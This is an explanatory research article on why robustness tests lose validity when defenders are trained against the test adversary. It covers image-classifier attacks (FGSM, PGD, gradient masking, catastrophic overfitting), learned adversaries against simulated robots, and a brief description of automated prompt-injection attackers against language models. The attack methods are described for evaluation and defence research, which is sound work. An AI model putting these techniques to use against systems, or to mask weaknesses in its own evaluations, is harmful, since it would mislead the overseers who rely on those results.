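# Training against the test adversary: how robustness evaluations lose their validity

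## Why a test adversary stops measuring once it is used for training

Adversarial testing examines how an AI system behaves when something is working against it. A program or person searches for inputs, moves or physical disturbances that make the system fail, and developers count how often the search succeeds. The searcher is the adversary, or attacker. The system under test is the defender, which papers also call the victim, protagonist or target. Defenders have included image classifiers, simulated walking robots, Go programs, and language models that read email and web pages for their users.

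Evaluators use a test adversary because ordinary testing is likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). An adversary that searches for failures has a much better chance.

A successful attack shows something the defender gets wrong, so developers can train on it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an automated attacker that writes prompt injections, which are pieces of text placed in material a language model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to generate training examples for its production models and, alongside other tests, to measure their progress. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in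 *PIPETTE*, describe combining these uses as common practice in industry and call it purple-teaming, a cybersecurity term (red for attack, blue for defence). They note that a research group that only wants a stress test discards the attacks its adversary produced while learning and evaluates the finished adversary on new tasks. A purple team instead keeps all the attacks that worked and trains the defender on them.

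Training a defender against the same adversary that tests it raises the defender's test score. The defender may have become harder to break in general, or it may have only learned to resist that one adversary, and the score can't distinguish between the two. Carlini and colleagues warned image-classification researchers about this in 2019. Their warning applies even to the strongest known attack, because an attack that was strongest before training is probably no longer the strongest against a defence trained to resist it.

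### Policies, rewards and threat models

A defender follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that chooses its next action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase a reward, a number that measures how well the defender did. The adversary has its own policy and reward. In the simplest case, a zero-sum game, the defender loses a point for every point the adversary gains.

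Once the defender's policy stops changing, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. The two-player game is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker, which can learn by trial and error from the defender's visible actions without seeing its weights. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial Policies* to attack simulated humanoid robots. Freezing the defender is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then leave it unchanged. A freshly trained attacker is a new opponent trained in this way against the finished defender.

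The threat model is the stated set of limits on what the attacker may know, what it may change and how many resources it may use. In image classification, the attacker usually may not change any pixel by more than a small amount. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a small number of unprivileged files, and gets a limited number of queries to the defender. It may not alter privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by an attacker that corrupts the network's weights.

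### The robustness gap

Write J(d, a) for the average score of defender d against adversary a, with higher numbers better for the defender. J might be accuracy on manipulated images, the share of tasks completed under attack, or wins minus losses. Let A be the set of all adversaries that the threat model allows. Robust training aims at

max over d of [ min over a in A of J(d, a) ].

The inner minimum is a defender's result against the allowed adversary that hurts it most, and the outer maximum selects the defender for which that result is best. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out this objective for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They measured loss where J measures success, so their inner problem, attacking a given network, is a maximum, and their outer problem, training the network, is a minimum. A good solution to the whole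 problem would amount to a guarantee, because a defender that does well against its worst allowed adversary does at least as well against all the others.

Nobody can usually solve the inner problem exactly. Training therefore puts some particular adversary t in the place of the minimum, and a report often gives J(d, t) as the result. The robustness gap is the difference between that figure and the one the objective asks for:

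gap = J(d, t) − min over a in A of J(d, a).

The gap cannot be negative, because the training adversary t is a member of A and the minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member. This argument requires t to follow the rules of the threat model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defined the same difference for any adversary an evaluation relies on, whether or not the defender trained against it, and named it the defender's "obscurity" to that adversary.

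They also explained how this differs from ordinary test error. The average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate, about as likely to be too high as too low, whereas a score against one adversary can only overstate robustness. Running more trials against t does not remove this bias, because it only makes the estimate of J(d, t) more precise.

An evaluation can overstate a defence's robustness by the full value of its score. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that had won a public competition on adversarial defences. The network was trained to clean manipulated images before they reached a classifier. With the denoiser, the classifier was 75% accurate on images that an attacker had prepared against the undefended classifier. Accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier together as a single network.

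### Why a new attacker gives only an upper bound

Suppose a tester trains a new attacker b against the frozen defender. Because b also belongs to A, J(d, b) is at least as large as the minimum over A. The new score is therefore an upper bound on the defender's worst-case performance, and J(d, t) − J(d, b) is a lower bound on the gap.

If b beats a defender that t could not beat, the gap is real and at least as large as b shows. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the defender may be robust or b may be a poor attacker. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defence works only if no allowed attack gets past it, which no list of failed attacks can establish. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on performance, but the proofs available in 2019 covered only small changes to specific examples and often required too much computation even for modestly sized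 networks.

In some games the true worst case is known, so we can measure how far short of it a competent attacker falls. A policy's exploitability is its weakness against its worst-case opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating it exactly means searching the whole tree of possible play, which is barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10^170. They instead trained an attacker by search and reinforcement learning, then tested it in a simplified no-limit hold'em against deliberately weak players whose exploitability they could work out on paper. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent wins 2.33 big blinds (the larger forced bet), summed over the two seats. The trained attacker won 1.61, or 69% of that. Local best response, an older hand-designed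 method, won 2.31 because its built-in assumption happened to match what the always-calling player does. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker beat local best response, winning 8.71 of a possible 8.80 compared with 5.69.

So no attacker is reliably the strongest, and a tester has to take the worst result over all the attackers tried. That result is still only an upper bound on the defender's worst-case performance, but it can reveal serious weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) applied local best response to leading poker programs, including the second and third best performers in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, even though they had done well against the opponents they faced in competition.

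The worst-case score can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones, as Timbers and colleagues illustrate with chess. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play gets the same worst possible score as a program that resigns on the first move, though most people would call the first a better player. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning.

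### Rock, paper, scissors

The children's game is simple enough to show the whole problem. The defender scores +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

| Defender plays | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper | Attacker plays scissors | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

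Suppose a defender in rock-paper-scissors always plays scissors and the training adversary always plays rock. The defender loses every game. Training teaches it to play paper instead, which raises its score against that adversary from −1 to +1, the maximum. If we then freeze the defender and train a new attacker, the attacker learns to play scissors and the defender scores −1. The gap between the trained defender's scores against the two adversaries is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest this game allows. The defender's worst-case score is −1 both before and after training, so its measured score rose by two points without any gain in robustness.

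Training against each new attacker in turn can leave the defender back where it started. Suppose a defender that plays paper is trained against scissors and learns rock. The next attacker learns paper, the defender moves to scissors, the attacker goes back to rock, and the defender returns to paper. Each of the defender's moves is logged as a sure loss turned into a sure win against the newest attacker. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces this cycling to a hidden assumption that the game is transitive. In a transitive game, each player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so whatever helps against one opponent helps against all. In a cyclic game, wins against some opponents come with matching losses against others. The paper proves that every game in the class it studies is a sum of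 a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remarks that few games are purely one or the other. The theorem covers only symmetric games, in which both sides choose from the same set of players. Prompt injection is not symmetric, but it is still important to ask how much of a defender's gain against its training adversary also helps against other attackers.

Playing each move a third of the time breaks the cycle. Against any fixed move, this defender wins a third of its games, ties a third and loses a third, for an average score of 0, so an attacker who mixes moves also averages 0. Every other mixture loses on average to at least one move. If the defender plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its average scores against the three moves are p − s, s − r and r − p. These add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when r = p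 = s. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the equal mixture as the game's only equilibrium.

On the original test, however, this defender scores 0 against rock, while paper scores +1. A team that ranked its versions by their score against the training adversary would discard the only one that no opponent can exploit.

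Adding adversaries to training helps only partly. Suppose the defender trains against two attackers, one that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, to maximize its lower average score against the two. Its best strategy is to play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which averages +1/3 against either. Against an attacker that always plays scissors, the same strategy averages −2/3. The gap between the training score and the score against the unseen attacker has shrunk from 2 to 1, and what remains comes entirely from the one move missing from training. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a tester who has seen only rock and paper reaches a different conclusion from one who has seen all three, and that without further assumptions no finite set of opponents rules out an unseen one that completes the cycle.

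### Four ways the test loses its validity

Real defenders are not choosing among three moves, and the gap can open by several routes, sometimes more than one at once.

The defender may adapt to the adversary's particular moves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot, trained against learned disturbances, that learns to walk in a predictable wind by pushing back against it at every step. The robot may then lose its balance when the wind stops.

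A defence may block the attacker's search without fixing the weakness. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction of change to the image that most increases the network's error. A defence that scrambles the gradient stops these attacks, but images that fool the network still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that 7 of 9 defences from one leading conference relied on some version of this effect.

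The test attacker may have a different name from the training attacker but share its origin or behave in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues give the example of two standard image attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, which are nearly identical apart from a random first step. A defender that survives both has therefore passed little more than one test.

Developers may also reduce a test's validity without training on it, by repeatedly using it to choose between versions of a model. Someone who chooses among existing rock, paper and scissors players by their score against rock will choose paper, the same player that training against rock produced.

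Vinitsky and colleagues guarded against the selection problem by following a common practice in machine learning, choosing their training settings on one set of altered simulations and reporting final scores on another. They did not use the score against the adversary to choose settings, because a high score there may only mean that the adversary was weak.

### The case for training on the adversary anyway

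Known failures are still worth fixing. If a developer finds an attack that leaks users' data, training against it matters more than keeping the test valid.

Attacks are also good training data, but they are scarce. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of attacks from human testers and real incidents are small, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. An adversary that keeps learning supplies new attacks that get harder as the defender improves. Gleave and colleagues see a similar value in adversaries for robots and games, because they expose weaknesses that do not appear when a defender trains only against opponents like itself.

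Training against one attack sometimes does protect against others. Uesato and colleagues, who reduced several other defences to near-zero accuracy, also tested an image classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was 47% against a gradient-following attack like the one used in its training. They then tried an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether training had merely hidden the weakness. Accuracy was 51%, and only 0.2% of images fooled the classifier under the new attack but not under the old one. They called the evidence far from conclusive, since accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on robustness, but a serious search for weaknesses that the first attack had missed found almost none.

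After training, the score against the training adversary is useful only as an upper bound on the defender's worst-case performance. If the old adversary can still break the defender, the repair has not worked. Developers therefore have good reason to run it again after every update, as they would rerun the test for a software bug they had already fixed. Evidence that the defender will withstand anything else has to come from attackers that had no part in building it.

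## Image classifiers trained against a one-step attack

Image classifiers provided an early and simple case of a test adversary losing its value through training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a fast, one-step attack, trained a classifier on it, and tested the classifier with the same attack. The classifier's error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. By 2017 other researchers had shown that classifiers trained this way could do well against the one-step attack and still fail against one that took more steps.

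An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can change every colour value in the image by up to a fixed budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels, which a person may not notice. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker also has the network's weights.

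### One step and many steps

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. For an image x with correct label y, a loss L that measures the network's error, and a budget ε, the attacked image is

x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign of the gradient ∇L shows whether raising a colour value would increase or reduce the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that increases it. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no allowed change could increase it more. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes together shift the output by ε·m·n, which can be large even when changing each value by ε is invisible.

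Neural networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

next x = clip( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ).

Clipping moves any colour value that has gone outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though failing to find a better attack does not prove that none exists.

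### How training can defeat the attack and leave the weakness

Suppose an attacker can change an image along a single direction, by at most 8. The one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image, finds that the loss is rising, and jumps to 8. Training then lowers the loss at 8, the only altered image it uses. This might lower the loss everywhere between 0 and 8, which would make the classifier robust. But it might also leave a hump, with the loss climbing to a peak at 3 and falling again before 8. The loss still rises at the original image, so the one-step attack still jumps to 8, where the classifier is now correct. An attack with steps of 2 moves to 2 and then to 4, where the slope has reversed, so it moves back to 2 and stays near the peak, where the classifier fails.

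The loss at 8 is low in both outcomes, so training on it does not distinguish between them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that one-step training of a flexible enough network has at least two very different best solutions. In one, the network resists every allowed change. In the other, called gradient masking, the network's gradient no longer leads the attack to the damaging changes. Unlike the fixed adversary in rock, paper, scissors, FGSM recomputes its attack from the current network at every update, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

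Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network that an earlier project had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The project had trained it against a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. With a budget of 16/256, this attack produced a 69.6% error rate on an ordinary Inception v3 but only 26.6% on the trained one, close to its 22.0% error rate on unaltered images. When they took a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same budget, the trained network's error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

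Even an attacker without the trained network's weights did better than the training attack. Images prepared against a different, undefended network fooled the trained one 36.3% of the time. The images Tramèr and colleagues prepared using the trained network were also unusually weak against other networks, producing a 31.1% error rate on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images prepared on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had simply learned to withstand strong attacks, there would be no obvious reason for images prepared on it to fool other networks less often.

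### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure can happen suddenly in a network that was fairly robust until then. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They wanted a substitute for PGD training that took less computation, because PGD needs a separate gradient computation for every attack step. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. They trained the same type of network against several attacks and tested each trained network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

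| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
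| Seven smaller steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked both attacks during a similar run. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gap between them grew from 3.4 to 86.7 percentage points. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that robustness had roughly doubled.

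They also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point. The cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 at the collapse, as gradient masking would predict. The same collapse occurred even in a one-layer network with four filters, where setting a single filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a one-step attack other than FGSM, and defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images.

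### Random starts, stronger attacks and borrowed attacks

To remedy this, Wong and colleagues began each one-step attack at a random point within the budget. As the table shows, this prevented the collapse at moderate step sizes and came within about five points of seven-step training, in 12 minutes instead of 69. They also used exact verification, which is stronger evidence than a failed attack. On handwritten digits, it showed that a small network trained with random-start FGSM correctly classified 96.8% of images under every change of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. So a weak training attack can produce real robustness, though the proof covers only small networks and that smaller budget.

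Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the remedy's recommended settings worked on CIFAR-10 up to a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy at 10/255. They also disputed why it worked. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts expose the network to more varied changes, whereas plain FGSM moves nearly every colour value by exactly the full budget. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD's training images to use full-budget changes too. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, because the straight-line approximation is better over short distances. When they stopped both kinds of training early, shortening the FGSM step to 7/255, with no randomness, gave almost the same accuracy as random starts.

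A stronger training attack is the more direct remedy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against seven-step PGD, and its accuracy fell only 4.2 points, from 50.0% against a seven-step attack to 45.8% against a 20-step one. Training this way is much slower, however, and adding a few steps does not always prevent collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM training. Their alternative, a penalty that keeps gradients at nearby inputs aligned, prevented the collapse at those budgets but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

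Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds attack images prepared against other, fixed networks to the training data. Because training doesn't change those networks, the defender can't lower its loss on these images by weakening the attack. They tested the method with 20 attacks transferred from networks they had left out of training. The worst of these produced a 27.0% error rate on an Inception ResNet v2 trained by the new method, compared with 34.5% on one trained only against its own one-step attacks. The method brought no comparable gain against attackers who had the model's weights and used several steps or a random first step.

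Tramèr and colleagues' model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, which ranked defences by average accuracy over all submitted attacks. The eventual winner, which used a different denoising technique, averaged 95.3% in the final round but only 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that added random noise to images before passing them to their network.

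### What work from 2025 and 2026 has settled

One-step training can now match multi-step training on the standard small benchmarks when it doesn't collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and training settings, and tested the trained models with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best multi-step method reached 50.49% accuracy after about 7,000 seconds of training, while LIET, a one-step method, reached 49.99% after about 2,600 seconds.

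Other methods remained unstable. ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, roughly what one collapsed run and two healthy ones would produce. The same runs averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, so PGD can miss a failure even though it exposed the failure of FGSM training. Pan and Yao had also kept the version of each network that scored best under 10-step PGD, which makes that attack less reliable as a final test.

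Researchers have not agreed on what causes the collapse. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write that a comprehensive understanding "remains elusive". They plotted a collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM at different step sizes and found that it formed a wave. The network did well at 6/255 but badly at 2/255, so a smaller change fooled it where a larger one did not. This wave closely resembles the hump in the example above. Their remedy varies the step size during training, returning to the idea of variety that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had tested. The two results are compatible if variety helps a one-step attack but is unnecessary for an attack that searches properly.

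*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. FGSM uses the correct label to compute how to alter an image, and after a collapse the alterations contain patterns that reveal the label. One network in the study, trained with random starts at a budget of 16/255, ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Further training on unaltered images helped briefly, but the failure returned.

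Two 2025 works describe other symptoms. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had used for more than one class. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* finds that, before the collapse, a few training attacks lower the loss they are supposed to raise. These accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the same event.

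*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse most closely. Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches while training a network with plain FGSM, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Moving from a robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so training had almost no signal to correct the drift. After the collapse, the network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke it. A tester who had switched from FGSM to three-step PGD would have wrongly believed they had an independent check.

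Pan's remedy tracks accuracy under ten-step PGD and resets the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops. It is an addition to a modified one-step method and does not save plain FGSM training from collapse. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. But only one of the four needed the reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One run of the underlying method also failed on test images while its ten-step PGD score on the validation images stayed high, so the reset would not have triggered. Collapse is now easier to detect and often avoidable on these benchmarks, but the problem is not solved.

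### The same budget, a different search

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, FGSM and PGD attacked the same network with the same knowledge and exactly the same perturbation budget. The drop in accuracy from 86.7% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD can therefore only come from how the attacks searched. Changes to text can't be measured as exactly, which complicates later re-attacks on published language-model defences.

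Exposing the weakness doesn't require extra computation. Tramèr and colleagues' random first step needed no additional gradient, yet it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Multi-step attacks do use more computation. Wong and colleagues' test takes 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

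## Simulated robots trained against learned disturbances

FGSM and PGD follow a fixed procedure for changing an image. Researchers who train robots in simulation often use an adversary that learns, a second neural network trained by trial and error to make the robot fail. Robots can overfit to this adversary even though it improves along with them. In 2020 Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots that coped well with their own adversary did very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits.

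### Two policies and a set of forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the basic method, RARL, to help robots trained in simulation work in the real world. A robot that learns to walk in simulation may fall over on a more slippery floor or with a heavier body, and designers can't list every such difference in advance. Pinto and colleagues treated all these differences as forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the point of contact. They reasoned that a policy able to withstand any disturbing force should also withstand modelling errors that act like such forces.

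RARL trains two policies, a protagonist (the defender) that controls the robot's joints and an adversary that pushes on the robot. At every time step, both receive the robot's full state and act. The game is zero-sum.

Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where the adversary could push. It pushed the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and both feet and the torso of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They also limited the size of the forces. With a limit of zero, the method becomes ordinary training. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the robot from ever succeeding.

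Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary, run the simulation, and update the protagonist to raise its reward.
2. Freeze the protagonist, run the simulation again, and update the adversary to lower that same reward.
3. Repeat, for 500 rounds on most of the robots.

Pinto and colleagues kept the adversary learning because they knew that a protagonist could overfit to a fixed one. But this doesn't guarantee robustness, because the protagonist and adversary can cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors.

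"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies per robot from different random starting points and compared them with ordinary training. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. It scored slightly lower than the best ordinary policy on Hopper and a swimming robot. RARL policies also held up better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

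In another test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies again did better than ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the training helped. But the test doesn't compare a RARL policy's score against the new adversary with its score against the old one, so it doesn't show how much the training score overstated robustness. The new adversaries also pushed on the same body parts as the old ones, and Pinto and colleagues attribute the good results to this similarity.

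### Exchanging adversaries between runs

Vinitsky and colleagues used a different kind of disturbance, in which the adversary adds its own commands to the robot's motor commands. The robot's commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The two limits apply separately, because a limit on the sum would let the robot cancel the adversary by always commanding the maximum.

Each robot was trained from a different random seed with its own adversary, then tested against the adversaries from every run. The scores form a cross-play table, with robots along one side and adversaries along the other, and each cell is based on 20 trials. The diagonal cells show how each robot scored against the adversary it trained with, which is what a developer would see at the end of training. The other cells show scores against adversaries the robot had not encountered in training.

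With one adversary per robot, scores were high along the diagonal and extremely poor everywhere else. The robustness gap was therefore large, and the off-diagonal scores may still understate it, because those adversaries had learned to defeat other robots. An adversary trained specifically against the robot being tested could do more damage.

Vinitsky and colleagues then gave each robot three adversaries. Large sets of opponents were already common in research on competitive games. The program picked one of the three at random at the start of each episode, and each adversary learned only from the episodes it played. The reward did not encourage the adversaries to differ. For that, the researchers relied on random starting weights, noise in training, and the expectation that if a robot overfit to one adversary, another could exploit the weakness. This time the robots did well both on and off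 the table's diagonal.

The three-adversary result is less certain than the failure with one adversary. Each cell in the three-adversary table averages over all three adversaries from a run, so the average could hide a single damaging one. The three adversaries also shared a fixed amount of training experience and may have been weaker, a possibility the researchers raise. Withstanding adversaries taken from other runs is also weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding freshly trained ones.

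### Why one adversary may not be enough

Vinitsky and colleagues trace the problem to the way RARL and similar methods search for one policy on each side, since a game may have no equilibrium between single policies. The general form of the game lets each side choose a probability distribution over whole policies, as a player does in rock, paper, scissors by choosing each move with equal probability.

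Adding randomness to the adversary's individual actions doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, a robot walks in wind that can blow from the north or the south with a strength of up to 1. Standard methods draw each action from a bell curve around a mean. With little spread, the wind is as predictable as before. With a mean of zero and a wide spread, the independent gusts mostly cancel. If the standard deviation is 1 per step, the average wind over 100 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Neither setting prepares the robot for a steady wind whose direction it doesn't know in advance, whereas two adversaries, one for each direction, could.

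Vinitsky and colleagues present this as intuition and say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. They also mention that a larger group may help because it is more likely to contain one strong adversary.

### Changed physics as a separate check

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the robots in simulations with altered physics and no adversary, to check that the three-adversary result was not just due to weak adversaries. The held-out tests below changed the friction of individual body parts, in eight combinations per robot. The last column shows domain randomization, a comparison method that varies mass and friction at random during training. Scores are averages over ten training runs.

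| Robot | Ordinary training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Randomized physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary still nearly doubled Hopper's score, so a defence can overfit badly to its adversary and still be better than no defence. The benefit was less reliable in the separate simulations used to choose training settings, where training against one adversary lowered Hopper's score from 1,182 to 1,094. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues got more consistent gains because they had chosen the points of attack carefully. On Ant, the difference between one adversary and three was small.

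The Hopper averages also hide that training with three adversaries gave much better protection against some changes and almost none against others. In five of the eight held-out tests, robots trained this way scored between 2,080 and 2,240, compared with 410 to 430 for ordinary training. In the other three, they scored about 600, compared with about 555. Robots trained with randomized physics scored at least 1,660 in those three tests, so the task was possible.

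Hopper's held-out score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then began to fall as more were added, perhaps because each adversary had less experience to learn from.

### Adversaries that corrupt what the robot senses

Other adversaries change what the robot's policy observes without affecting its body, as a faulty or hacked GPS unit would misreport a car's position without moving the car. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can change every number in the observation at every step, up to a fixed limit, much like the limit on pixel changes in attacks on images.

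A policy can be vulnerable to false observations even when no neural network is involved. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the exact optimal policy for an agent crossing a small grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also used earlier observations and moves could almost eliminate the damage.

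Zhang and colleagues also trained neural networks against frozen robot policies to find the most damaging false observations. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. An undefended Ant policy normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced its score to 268, and the robot nearly stopped moving. SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

They then used the attack for training, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Like RARL, ATLA updates the attacker against a frozen defender, then the defender against a frozen attacker, and repeats. They added a memory to the defender and, in the strongest version, a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its action much when its observation changes slightly. For each method they trained 21 agents, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. The score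 was the lowest over six types of attack, which included hundreds of separate adversaries.

By this measure, the strongest version of ATLA scored 3,765 on Ant. It scored 716 without the smoothness penalty, and 33 without the penalty or the memory. The penalty alone, with no adversary in training, scored 2,511. So on this robot the learned adversary helped a good deal, but only when combined with a defence that didn't depend on any particular attacker.

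### A stronger attacker with the same budget

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a more efficient attack called PA-AD. SA-RL has to learn which false observation to send, which is hard when an observation contains many numbers (111 for Ant). One part of PA-AD instead learns which direction to push the robot's action, and another calculates which change to the observation, within the budget, pushes the action furthest in that direction. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the policy's network for this calculation. Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of ATLA already allowed such access, since it included attacks that use the defender's gradients.

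PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training adversary. The table shows each defence's average score against newly trained attackers of both types, and includes the smoothness penalty alone for comparison.

| Robot | Smoothness only, SA-RL | Smoothness only, PA-AD | ATLA, SA-RL | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, SA-RL | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
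| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

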